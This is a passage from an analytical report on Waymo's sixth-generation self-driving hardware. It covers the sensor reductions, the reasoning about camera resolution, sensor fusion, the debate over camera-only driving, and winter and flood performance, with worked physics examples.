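| Driving itself with a specialist | Before February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Driverless with employees | February 2026 | No sign by early December 2026 |
| First public riders | Summer 2026 | Expected in 2027 |

Waymo had promised road tests by late 2025, and Reid (2025), in *Waymo to replace aging robotaxi fleet with new Hyundai Ioniq 5*, reported in November that they were under way in San Francisco. Waymo did not announce until July 2026 that the cars were "beginning" to drive themselves with a specialist present. People presumably drove them for most of the eight months in between to record data and check the sensors. Moving the Driver to a second car evidently takes more than installing the equipment and software.

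The Ioniq 5 could still go from road tests to driverless rides faster than the Ojai, which took at least 18 months. It will have done so if employees are riding without a specialist before about May 2027.

Hyundai's deliveries fit that timetable. 新浪汽车's *基于艾尼氪5打造，现代2026Q4交付首批Waymo自动驾驶出租车* (2026) reports that Hyundai told investors in August to expect the first robotaxis to reach Waymo in the fourth quarter of 2026. Popa, writing in September, says the first cars not meant purely for testing will arrive "this quarter", which would be the third, but Hyundai's own date seems more reliable. autoguia.ec's *Hyundai y Waymo se alistan para revolucionar el transporte* (2026) puts the launch in 2027. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, has spoken of building "tens of thousands" for Waymo but gave no deadline, so the figure is little guide to how soon they will be on the road.

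Waymo may eventually need a third model. Levin, in InsideEVs, quotes the company as saying that Europe will require a "small vehicle form factor", and neither the Ojai nor the Ioniq 5 is especially small by European standards.

Motional, Hyundai's own self-driving company, has shown that an Ioniq 5 can work as a driverless taxi. It began a paid service in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*). Riders book the cars through Uber. The service follows a pilot that began in 2022 and has only "a handful of vehicles" (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). Motional uses its own driving system, so Hyundai now supplies the same model to two competing robotaxi companies. Waymo's robotaxi business is by far the larger, but Motional was the first of the two to carry paying passengers in an Ioniq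 5 with nobody at the wheel.

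## How the sixth-generation sensors work with fewer parts

Waymo now has fewer sensors to fit to each new model. A sixth-generation Ojai carries 23 cameras, lidars and radars, down from 40 on a fifth-generation I-PACE.

| Sensor | Fifth generation (I-PACE) | Sixth generation (Ojai) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | −16 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | −17 |

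The total number of sensors fell by 42.5%, so the "42%" in many press reports is right. Waymo removed 17 sensors, 16 of them cameras, which cut the number of cameras by 55%. newmobility.news wrongly applied the 42% to cameras alone, and Electrek wrongly reported fewer radars. InsideEVs reported that the new system has 16 cameras, which cannot be right if Waymo uses "less than half" as many as before. It may have mistaken the number of cameras removed for the number remaining.

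Waymo's publications confirm most of the fifth-generation sensor count. Its general description of the Driver lists 29 cameras on the I-PACE. When it introduced the fifth generation, Waymo (2020) described one lidar with a 360-degree view and four more around the sides of the car. The figure of six radars comes from 9to5Google. Waymo published the sixth-generation camera, lidar and radar counts in August 2024, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* gives the same numbers for the Ojai. None of these totals includes the external microphones, whose number Waymo does not give.

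The total number of sensors is a crude measure of what a car can detect, because it counts a lidar the same as a camera. The RT6 from Baidu, which runs robotaxis in China, has about as many cameras as Waymo now uses but twice as many lidars. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 12 cameras, eight lidars, six radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors for the RT6. Ultrasonic sensors are the short-range kind that ordinary cars use for parking.

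### Cameras with more pixels

Cameras can read lights and signs, but they do not measure distance directly. Software has to estimate distance from an object's apparent size, the point where the object meets the road, or the slight difference between two cameras' views.

Waymo says its new 17-megapixel image sensors let it cover the car's surroundings with fewer cameras than 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would require. The arithmetic supports this, but the gain is smaller than the pixel counts suggest. Pixels are spread over both the width and height of an image, so the detail along any one line grows only with the square root of the total. For the same field of view, 17 megapixels gives √(17/8), or about 1.46 times, the linear detail of 8 megapixels, and √(17/5), or about 1.84 times, that of 5.

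A pedestrian 200 metres away is about seven seconds ahead of a car travelling at 65 miles an hour. The lens angles of the new cameras are not public, but *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which describes a research dataset recorded by Waymo's cars, gives a horizontal field of view of 50.4 degrees for the front camera. If a new camera has the same angle and an image 1.5 times as wide as it is tall, its picture covers a strip 188 metres wide at that distance. A 17-megapixel image of that shape is about 5,050 pixels across, or about 27 pixels per metre. The table assumes a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide.

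| Image sensor | Pixels across the image | Pedestrian's height in pixels | Pedestrian's width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 megapixels | 2,740 | 25 | 7 |
| 8 megapixels | 3,460 | 31 | 9 |
| 17 megapixels | 5,050 | 46 | 13 |

When a person is 46 pixels tall in the image, software has a better chance of telling them from a post or noticing which way they face.

Waymo has to divide those extra pixels between a sharper picture and a wider view. With the same lens, each camera gets a sharper picture of the same area, so Waymo still needs the same number of cameras. Removing cameras requires wider lenses, which make each pixel cover more of the scene. In the example, a 17-megapixel camera with the detail of an 8-megapixel one could cover about 69 degrees instead of 50, so a full ring would take six cameras instead of eight. If the old cameras had 5 megapixels, it would take five.

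That is a cut of 25% to 37.5%, well short of 55%. A wider lens also covers more above and below, so one camera may replace two at different heights, which could account for much of the rest. Waymo may also have given up some overlap, but the amount is hard to estimate because the company has not said how many pixels the old cameras had or where each of the 13 new ones points.

Using fewer cameras saves Waymo housings, lenses, cables and connectors, but the computer may have as much data to process as before. If all 13 cameras have the new 17-megapixel image sensor, they produce 221 million pixels each time they take a picture. The previous 29 cameras would have produced 145 million at 5 megapixels each, or 232 million at 8. *TURBO* (2025), a paper on sending data from self-driving cars to remote computers, estimates from public driving datasets that a single camera can generate between 479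 megabits and 1.8 gigabits a second.

Darkness and glare are harder to deal with than distance. Packing more pixels into a chip of the same size makes each one smaller, so it collects less light. Waymo says its new imager still beats other automotive cameras in low light and in dynamic range, the span between the darkest and brightest parts of a scene that a camera can record at once. It says the cameras can pick out details in deep shadow while headlights shine straight at them. Waymo compares an image from its own camera with one from a conventional automotive camera, but gives no measurements. Waymo is also the only source for the claim that the new cameras outperform the fifth-generation ones.

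Waymo does not claim that the sixth-generation cameras have a longer maximum range than the fifth-generation ones. In 2020 it said the fifth generation could identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. For the sixth, it promises overlapping views from its sensors "up to 500 meters away".

### Lidar, radar and microphones

According to *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of self-driving hardware and software, lidar depends less than a camera on how bright the scene is because it supplies its own light. But a dark or distant surface may return too little of that light to detect. Highly reflective surfaces, such as road signs designed to reflect headlights, can return so much that false points appear around them. Waymo says it has redesigned the new lidar to reduce this distortion.

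A roof lidar has a long view over traffic, but the car's body hides the ground close to the doors and bumpers, so Waymo adds short-range lidars lower down. These help the car pass a cyclist or an opening car door, and they give the software exact distances to objects in the camera images. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the four new lidars as a roof unit plus short-range ones, which suggests that Waymo reduced the short-range lidars from four to three.

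In February, Waymo described the short-range lidars as accurate to the centimetre, which requires timing a light pulse to within about 67 trillionths of a second. Six months later, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credited lidar with "millimeter precision". Both could be true, since precision can mean how closely repeated measurements agree, not how close they are to the real distance. The centimetre figure is more useful for driving. Waymo also says the new lidar's range is longer than the old one's, which it put at over 300 metres, but gives no new figure.

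Waymo reduced the number of every kind of sensor except radar. Radar reaches further than lidar but locates objects less accurately, according to *Moving Forward*. It can measure speed directly, but only for movement towards or away from it. Someone crossing the road at a right angle to the radar beam produces almost no change in the echo's frequency, even when running.

Ordinary car radar also has trouble with stationary objects. Bridges, signs and parked cars all return echoes, and a radar with poor resolution can't easily distinguish a stopped car in the lane from a metal sign above it. Carmakers have often dealt with this by having the software ignore many stationary echoes. Imaging radar's finer resolution helps, and Waymo said in 2020 that its version was better at tracking things that were "moving, barely moving, or stopped". For the sixth generation, Waymo has adopted more sensitive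 radar chips and written new software to process the echoes. It says this improves performance in rain and snow, but again it hasn't published a test.

The microphones, which Waymo calls external audio receivers or EARs, pick up sirens and railway crossings. Sound reaches the nearest microphone first, and the software can work out the direction from the delays. For two microphones half a metre apart, the delay is at most about 1.5 milliseconds. Waymo places them around the dome on the roof, where it says they pick up less wind noise at high speed. Echoes from buildings can still make a siren seem to come from the wrong street. The microphones are useful mainly because sound travels round corners, so the car can start to make way for an ambulance that its other sensors can't detect. Waymo says this happens "often" but gives no rate.

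### Combining the signals

The software combines these different kinds of data into one picture of the road, which engineers call sensor fusion. It first has to align the measurements, because the sensors sit in different places and do not all record at the same instant. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves more than half a metre in a twentieth of a second. The software can then match a patch of camera image with the lidar points and radar echo from the same object.

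Waymo (2021) illustrates its fifth-generation system with the example of a camera that detects a stop sign. The camera recognises the shape and colour, but the sign may be only a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Lidar can help the software tell the difference by showing whether there is a solid object of the right size in the right place. The software can also check Waymo's detailed maps to see whether it should expect a stop sign there.

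In a harder case, a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out from between parked cars at night, 30 metres ahead of an Ojai travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. An oncoming car's headlights shine from just behind the pedestrian.

In headlight glare, the forward camera may record little more than a bright glow with a dark shape at its edge. A camera with high dynamic range can keep some detail in that shape, typically by combining a short exposure for the headlights with a longer one for the rest of the scene. A second camera elsewhere on the van gets the glare at a slightly different angle, which may or may not help.

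Headlights interfere much less with lidar, which filters out most light at other wavelengths. A laser pulse takes about 200 billionths of a second to reach the pedestrian 30 metres away and return. Dark clothing weakens the reflection, but the pedestrian is well within the lidar's range, which Waymo says is hundreds of metres. A person-sized cluster of points appears where the road was empty a moment before.

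Radar also detects an echo from that position, and the headlights don't affect it. Its speed measurement helps less here, because if the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres a second and starts three metres to one side of the van's path, only about 0.14 metres a second of that movement is towards the van. The radar has to distinguish the person mainly by position, which is difficult beside a row of parked cars and is a good reason to use imaging radar. The microphones don't help in this situation.

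The software now has a solid object from lidar, a radar echo in the same place and perhaps a human outline from the camera. It can work out from successive lidar measurements that the object is moving into the lane, even if the camera cannot yet confirm that it is a person. If the van takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at six metres per second squared, it stops in about 16 metres. If glare delayed detection by one second, the van would need 27 of the 30 metres available.

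This is how the design should work, not a record of a test. In this scene, none of the sensors can reliably detect the pedestrian while a parked van is in the way, so the Driver has to slow down near places where someone might step out.

### What the removed cameras did

Sensor fusion and redundancy overlap but are different. If bright light dazzles a camera, lidar and radar can both still detect that something is in the road, but neither can read a traffic light. To keep reading the lights, the car needs another camera covering the same direction.

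According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the system has to detect the failure of any sensor, and then either end the trip safely or have enough redundancy to keep driving adequately. By that standard, a car can go without a duplicate of every camera if its remaining sensors are enough to get it to a safe place to stop.

The fifth generation had several layers of cameras. *Tech deep dive* (Grant, 2020) describes a long-range camera above the windscreen and six cameras at about waist height, whose views overlapped with one another and with those of the four short-range lidars. The lidars detected nearby obstacles and the cameras helped identify them. The car also had peripheral cameras that could see round a lorry in front, so it could judge whether to overtake.

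Higher resolution cannot make up for a lost viewpoint. A camera in the middle of the roof will not show what is behind a lorry, however many pixels it has, while a cheap one at the corner of the car might. Waymo says it chose the positions of the new sensors carefully, so the Ojai may still have cameras at its corners, but removing 16 cameras must have removed some viewpoints.

Each remaining camera also matters more. If one fails, or a leaf sticks to its lens, the gap in the car's view is likely to be wider than it would have been on the I-PACE. But with fewer cameras to fail, the Ojai would need repairs less often. If each camera had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a car with 29 cameras would have a 25% chance of at least one failure, and a car with 13 would have a 12% chance.

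A second camera beside the first is a good defence against a broken cable, but low sun is likely to dazzle both. A lidar is a better backup against the sun because it fails for different reasons than a camera. Waymo's decision to remove cameras while keeping all the radars and most of the lidars makes sense if it is more concerned about glare, darkness and dirt than about broken parts. Waymo says it kept its "safety-critical redundancies". To check that, an outsider would need to know which directions two or more sensors still cover and how the car behaves when engineers switch one off. Waymo's two posts on the new hardware include neither.

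The sensors don't protect a car from a failed computer, steering motor or brake. Waymo handles those failures with backup steering and brakes and a second computer, which runs all the time and can stop the car if the main one fails. Separate collision-avoidance systems can also brake on their own. Backup brakes don't make up for a failure to detect a pedestrian, so the car also needs working sensors.

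Software mistakes are a further problem, because the car can make a bad decision even when all its sensors work perfectly. The closed-lane incidents behind the November 2026 recall may have been of this kind. A separate AI system checks each path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this check a "hard backstop", but it evidently did not stop the cars in those incidents.

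### The case for cameras alone

Tesla has taken the opposite approach to sensors. It sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which needs a human ready to take over, and it is trying to develop the same technology into a driverless taxi service. FSD used to combine cameras with radar. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes NHTSA as saying that it now "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras".

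There is a reasonable case for using cameras alone. People drive with two eyes and no lidar, so images must contain enough information to drive as well as a person does. Cameras are cheap, so Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect far more driving data than a few thousand robotaxis could. Each additional type of sensor also needs calibration, cleaning and its own software.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has gone further and argued that lidar and radar can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between sensors when they disagree. This argument had some force against older car radar. If the software acts on a false echo from a bridge, the car may brake hard for nothing, but if it gives radar readings little weight, the radar adds little. The argument is weaker against imaging radar and lidar, which can show that the bridge is overhead.

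Disagreement between sensors can also be useful. In Waymo's example of the reflected stop sign, the conflict between camera and lidar reveals the mistake. A car with only cameras would avoid the conflict but might still stop for the reflection. When the software can't determine which sensor is right, it can slow the car down until it does.

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov responded to the argument for using only cameras, without naming Tesla, in a summer 2026 talk at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that more sensors bring higher performance "but also means higher complexity", and that human drivers are a "proof of existence" for driving by sight. He conceded that cameras alone were a reasonable choice for a company that wanted roughly human performance or a driver-assistance product. But Electrek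 (2026) reports his argument that "weak sensing" reaches a limit on safety well before the superhuman level that Waymo wants.

Part of the dispute is about how safe a robotaxi has to be. If it only has to be as safe as an ordinary driver, the comparison with human eyes is a strong argument for using only cameras. The comparison is much weaker support for the claim that cameras can make a car several times safer. Human drivers crash in the dark and in low sun partly because they cannot see well enough, and a camera-only system has the same limitation, though it never gets tired and can monitor every direction at once.

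Waymo overstates its evidence when it calls its 200 million driverless miles proof that cameras "aren't enough". The cars drove all those miles with cameras, lidar and radar together, so the miles are evidence that the combination works, but they don't show how the same cars would have done without lidar. Waymo reported in September that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lidar either, because Waymo also differs from human drivers in its maps, software and choice of roads. A proper test would run the same Driver in the same situations with lidar and radar switched off, and Waymo could do much of this in simulation.

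Some outside evidence supports Waymo's position. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine incidents and upgraded the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the stage that usually comes before a recall.

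The agency's findings are more informative than the number of crashes. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In each additional crash it found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A lidar or radar might well have detected that vehicle in glare, and would also have given the system a way to detect that its cameras were missing something.

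This still does not show that cameras cannot be enough. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time, and better software might fix any failure to do so. Nine crashes is also a small number among millions of cars, although Electrek reports that the agency suspects there were more. The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

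Waymo's research model EMMA makes driving decisions from camera images alone, without lidar or radar. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, noted that by June 2025 Waymo had not said whether it would ever use EMMA in its cars. Two months later, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai still defended lidar and radar as important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). The sixth generation fits that position, since Waymo removed more than half the cameras but only one lidar.

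Tesla has now operated driverless cars with cameras alone. Carscoops (2026) put Tesla's reported total at 380,000 driverless miles in August, against 220 million for Waymo. At the collision rate Hubbard gives for Waymo in California, a fleet would be expected to have about two collisions in 380,000 miles, too few to show whether Tesla's cars are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's.

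## What harsher weather means: rain, snow, ice and floods

Weather is one of Waymo's main reasons for keeping lidar and radar, but it also causes problems that no sensor can solve. According to Waymo (2022), wet roads create reflections in camera images, fog and rain alter the sensor data, droplets and ice foul the sensors, and slippery roads reduce grip. Snow also hides lane markings, kerbs and signs.

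To drive in "harsher weather", the car has to see through rain, spray and falling snow, keep its sensors clean, work out where the road is when snow covers it, and stop and steer on a slippery surface. In its February announcement, Waymo described improvements in sensing and sensor cleaning but didn't mention grip or hidden lane markings.

### Seeing through rain, spray and snow

Snowflakes scatter a lidar's light on the way out and again on the way back, so its range shrinks quickly. If the snow removes half the light in every 100 metres, a quarter survives the 200-metre round trip to a car 100 metres away, and less than 2% survives the round trip to a car 300 metres away. The echo also weakens with distance, as it would in clear air.

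The flakes return echoes of their own. An echo weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a flake five metres away returns an echo about 400 times as strong as one from an equally reflective patch of the same size at 100 metres. Software can remove many of these false echoes because a flake moves between measurements, while a parked car does not. One pulse can also produce several echoes, and the last often comes from the solid object behind the snow. Spray from a lorry is harder to remove because it forms a dense cloud that moves with the lorry. Waymo says its new lidar penetrates heavy spray on freeways better, but gives no measurements.

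Cameras lose contrast in falling snow. American weather observers class snowfall as heavy when visibility drops to a quarter of a mile, about 400 metres. At that distance a dark object is almost indistinguishable from the white background, and the high resolution of a 17-megapixel camera cannot restore the lost contrast. At night the car's headlights reduce contrast further by lighting up the nearest flakes.

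Gizmodo describes a possible remedy called gated imaging, in which a camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back. Light takes a third of a microsecond to travel 50 metres and return, so a camera that waits that long does not record reflections from flakes nearer than 50 metres. It still cannot recover the light that those flakes scattered. Waymo does not list such a camera among the Ojai's sensors.

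Radar is the sensor least affected by bad weather. Car radars usually have a wavelength of about four millimetres, thousands of times longer than that of a lidar's light, and dry snow barely weakens the signal. Heavy rain weakens it more. At 25 millimetres an hour, rain removes roughly 60% of the signal over the round trip to an object 200 metres away, which usually leaves enough to detect a car. But radar can't read signs or detect painted lines, so a car with only radar left should look for somewhere to stop.

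The car also has to estimate visibility. Waymo wrote in 2022 that its system classified the weather partly from raindrops on the sensors' windows, and that it combined its sensor data with readings from dedicated visibility instruments. In its January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo said its cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. It mentioned as a benefit that the surrounding traffic usually slows down too.

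### Wipers and heaters

A human driver can look round a patch of dirt on the windscreen, but a sensor's window is much smaller. A blob of slush five millimetres across and ten centimetres from a lidar's optics can block or weaken the view of a strip five metres wide, enough to hide a car, at a distance of 100 metres.

The Ojai has at least ten wipers, including the two on its windscreen. The small ones, no more than 76 millimetres long, clean the sensor pods. *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, a repost of a Verge article, describes tiny wipers for the roof lidar and more powerful heaters for all the sensors.

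The car needs both a wiper and a heater, because a wiper clears slush and loose snow but tends to slide over ice frozen to the surface. A one-millimetre film of ice on a window ten centimetres square weighs about nine grams, and melting it takes about 3,000 joules. A 30-watt heater would take at least 100 seconds, and longer in a cold wind. It is better to warm the window before ice forms, so the car has to predict the weather.

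When Waymo presented the sixth generation in August 2024, it said it protected each sensor partly because a robotaxi may stand outside for hours and then have to collect a passenger, with no owner to brush off the snow. It also said it could fit different cleaning equipment to cars in colder places, so an Ojai in Los Angeles may not have everything that one in Denver has. Prentzel (2026), reporting on the Denver launch for The Colorado Sun, mentions "enhanced cleaning mechanisms" for snow. It isn't clear whether these are better than the ones on other Ojais or only better than those on the old Jaguars.

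Wipers can't protect sensors from hail. Morteza Lahijanian, who works on autonomy algorithms at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked in The Denver Gazette (2025) how Waymo would deal with hailstones that could damage the roof sensors. Waymo had said a year earlier that its fifth-generation cars already operated in hail, but it didn't say how large the hailstones were.

### Finding the road when snow covers it

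Many modern cars stay in their lane by using cameras to track the painted lines, which fails when snow covers them. MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025) explains that Waymo can use lidar and a digital map instead. The software finds the car's position by matching the shapes that lidar measures, such as buildings, poles and walls, to those on the map. It can then use the map to work out where the lane lines should be.

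Snow interferes with this method too. Ploughs pile it along the roadside, where it buries kerbs and creates shapes that are not on the map. With enough tall objects in view, the software can probably still find its position, but other drivers may no longer be using the mapped lanes. After a snowfall they often follow the tyre tracks of the cars in front, and a three-lane road can become a two-lane road whose lanes straddle the painted lines. A robotaxi that keeps to its mapped lane would then be out of line with the traffic. To avoid this, the car needs to take account of how other road users behave, which Waymo says its system does.

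Lahijanian also asked how the sensors would read signs under snow. SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming* reports a related worry from Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, that partly covered signs and markings could confuse robotaxis unless developers have trained the software on them specifically. A map largely solves the problem for permanent signs, because it can show a stop sign that the sensors can't read. It doesn't help with temporary signs at roadworks, and it can't show whether a traffic light is red. Snow can stick to traffic lights because LED lamps often give off too little heat to melt it.

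### Stopping on snow and ice

Grip limits how hard any car can brake. The friction coefficient, μ, is the greatest force the tyres can exert along the road divided by the weight they carry. A car travelling at speed v needs a braking distance of at least v²/(2μg), whatever its mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The table gives typical friction values, and real roads vary a good deal around them.

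| Surface | Friction coefficient | Braking distance from 45 mph | Time to stop | Highest speed for stopping within 30 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.7 | 30 metres | 3 seconds | 38 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 100 metres | 10 seconds | 22 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 200 metres | 20 seconds | 16 mph |

The last column allows half a second for the car to react. At 45 miles an hour, that half second would add ten metres to each braking distance.

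Waymo says its sensors' overlapping views reach 500 metres, more than twice the distance the car needs to stop on level ice from 45 miles an hour. That range helps the car stop in time for anything it can see from far off, such as a queue of stationary traffic on a straight road. Waymo says it built in more range than the car needs in good conditions so that enough remains in bad weather. If snow cut the range to 250 metres, the car could still just stop on the same ice from the same speed.

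A downhill slope can eliminate that margin. On a 5% slope, gravity cancels half of the braking force that ice allows, which doubles the stopping distance to about 410 metres, and on a 10% slope the brakes can't stop the car.

Range also doesn't help with things that appear suddenly. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 30 metres ahead of an Ojai travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, the van can stop in about 14.5 metres on a dry road, assuming the table's friction value and a half-second reaction time. On packed snow it would hit the pedestrian at about 19 kilometres an hour, and on ice at about 31, even if the sensors detected the person at once. The only remedy is to drive more slowly past places where someone might step out.

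Steering depends on the same grip. Without braking, a car can take a bend with a radius of 50 metres at up to about 41 miles an hour on a dry road, but only about 16 on ice. Braking in the bend uses some of the grip needed for turning, so the car has to slow down before the bend.

### How the car can tell that a road is slippery

A car needs a reasonable estimate of the grip ahead to choose a safe speed. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface. When the system detects less traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking.

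The car will usually detect objects on the road well before it can recognise the surface. From a sensor two metres above the ground, the road 100 metres ahead appears at an angle of about one degree, so a thin film of clear ice is hard to tell from a wet patch. At 45 miles an hour, a car that recognises the ice from 50 metres away will reach it in about two and a half seconds. It has to do most of its braking before then, because it can lose only a little speed on the ice.

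The wheels provide better information, but only once the car is on the slippery part. Even then, gentle braking reveals little. If the car slows at one metre per second squared without skidding, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.1, but it could also be 0.7. The car would have to brake harder to narrow that range.

Robert Chen of Waymo told The Verge that when one car meets a slippery patch, it sends the location to the rest of the fleet. The first car to reach the patch gets no such warning. Sharing locations should work well where there are many cars, but Prentzel reports "dozens" of vehicles across 60 square miles of Denver, or perhaps one per square mile, so a patch of ice could form and melt without a Waymo ever crossing it.

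Good winter tyres would help directly because they raise the friction coefficient. Waymo's post on winter driving mentions tyres only in a joke at the end.

### California's snow exclusion

The operating domain that Waymo filed in California on 28 January 2026 does "not at this time" allow driverless operation of the Ojai or the I-PACE when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway. The claim about extreme winter weather came fifteen days later.

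The two statements are consistent. Waymo's announcement was about future markets, and the filing covered what its cars could do without a driver in California at the time. Waymo had left its description of the weather unchanged since an earlier application, which the Department of Motor Vehicles approved in March 2025. Most of its Californian customers live where snow rarely settles, so it had little commercial reason to seek approval for snow. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that the Ojai can't drive on snow.

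It does mean that the first employee rides could not have tested the winter claim even if heavy snow had fallen in San Francisco in February, because Waymo would have had to stop its driverless Ojais or put specialists back in them.

The wording excludes only snow and ice on the road, so a driverless car could continue through a flurry that melted as it landed. Waymo was evidently more willing to rely on its sensors in falling snow than on the rest of the system on a snow-covered road. The exclusion also applies only to driverless operation, so Waymo can still test in the Sierra Nevada with a specialist at the wheel.

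### Winter tests

Waymo was testing in snow long before the sixth-generation Driver. Fortune (2017) reports tests around Lake Tahoe in 2012 and again in March 2017. Waymo (2017) described its plans for Michigan that October. More recent tests are harder to date because Waymo tends to list places without saying when it visited them.

| Period | Place | Vehicle | Specialist at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
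| 2012 | Lake Tahoe | Lexus | Presumably |
| March 2017 | Lake Tahoe | Chrysler Pacifica | Presumably |
| Winter 2017–18 | Michigan | Chrysler Pacifica | Not stated |
| Up to October 2025 | Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada | Not stated | Not stated |
| Winter 2025–26 | Denver | I-PACE and Ojai | Yes |

The tests before November 2017 presumably had someone at the wheel, because Waymo did not begin regular driverless operation on public roads until then. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* adds Buffalo and Novi, Michigan, to the list of places.

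By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions. Those miles are enough to collect many examples of slush, snowbanks and dirty sensors for training the software, but far too few to measure how often the cars crash. At the collision rate Hubbard gives for Waymo in California, the cars would average 0.3 collisions in 50,000 miles, so Waymo could have had none even if its cars were several times more likely to crash in snow.

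Waymo can fill some of the gap in simulation and on closed courses, where it makes its cars lose traction on ice. It has used simulation to prepare for events as rare as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. However, a simulated skid is only as realistic as the model of the tyres and the ice, and the Ojai's tyres and weight distribution differ from the I-PACE's. Data from the I-PACE should help the software recognise snow, but will be less useful for learning how the Ojai skids.

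In the same post, Waymo wrote that its system "successfully navigates" rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was using the same approach to develop the system's abilities in snow. Less than four months later, after one winter, it described the sixth generation as ready to expand into extreme winter weather. Neither the post nor the announcement gives results from that winter.

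### Denver, the first snowy market

Denver should be the real test of the Driver in winter weather. TNW puts Denver's average snowfall at about 56 inches a year (47 by the 30-year normal at the airport), compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service. Axios calls Denver the first Waymo market with meaningful winter weather.

Waymo brought both generations of its Driver to Denver in the autumn of 2025. It had announced that the newer one was "engineered to autonomously sustain operations in harsher climates" (Waymo, 2025). But the winter that followed was warm and dry. Waymo said data from snowier cities would help the whole fleet, according to Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026). Westword reported that about a dozen vehicles had by then spent five months mapping Denver, with employees in the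 driver's seat.

Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, reported in August that Ojais had been carrying employees in Denver for more than a month, so the public service opened before Waymo had run driverless cars through a winter there.

TNW noted that Waymo did not say at the launch whether the cars would drive in snow. Waymo had said that they are designed to stop safely when conditions get too bad. Stopping is sensible in a sudden hailstorm but works less well in a snowstorm that lasts all day, because the road gets worse while the car waits and a parked robotaxi may be in the way of the ploughs.

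The better approach is to stop sending cars out before that happens. In an October 2025 post, Waymo promises "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions", but gives no snow depth, temperature or visibility at which it would stop service. According to The Verge, Waymo may pause service if the roads are unsafe and most people are staying at home, which it expects to be rare.

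Colorado leaves this decision to Waymo. Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) explains that a 2017 state law requires companies only to comply with state and federal driving laws, and bars cities and counties from adding their own restrictions. California requires Waymo to declare its weather limits. The European Union makes these limits part of a vehicle's official approval, according to TNW, so Waymo will have to define the winter conditions its vehicles can handle before it opens its planned service in Munich.

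There seems to be no public account of how the Ojais performed in Denver's first snow of autumn 2026, or of whether Waymo kept them running. A count of the hours Waymo offered rides while snow lay on the roads would be far better evidence than a list of test sites. It would also show how often Waymo waits for better weather before running the Ojai, which Prentzel's report describes as "all-weather".

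### The flood recall

The best-documented weather failure of 2026 involved flooding. On 1 May Waymo reported to NHTSA that 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems might have a defect. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, describes how the software could let a car on a faster road slow down and then drive into standing water, where it might lose control and crash.

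Waymo had already made a temporary change that restricted operations more tightly in bad weather and updated the cars' maps. The change reached every affected vehicle by 20 April. In May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing one.

Water is difficult for every sensor on the car. A still surface acts as a mirror, so at a shallow angle most of the laser and radar signal bounces away from the car. The missing laser returns leave a hole in the point cloud, and cameras record a reflection of the sky or the buildings opposite. Even when the car detects water, it cannot directly measure the depth, because muddy water hides the road.

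The danger of floodwater depends on its depth. If a car has an underside of eight square metres, water that rises 30 centimetres above it can lift 2.4 tonnes, about the weight of a large electric car. The tyres lose most of their grip before the car floats. On a fast road even a few millimetres of water can be dangerous, because the tyres may not push it aside quickly enough to stay in contact with the road.

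The car can estimate the water's depth indirectly. If its map includes the height of the road surface, the road's height at the water's edge gives the water level, and subtracting the height of the road's lowest point gives the greatest depth. The car can also look at how far the water rises up the wheels of the cars ahead. Both methods require some reasoning about the scene, much like a human driver's.

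### Sensing or judgement?

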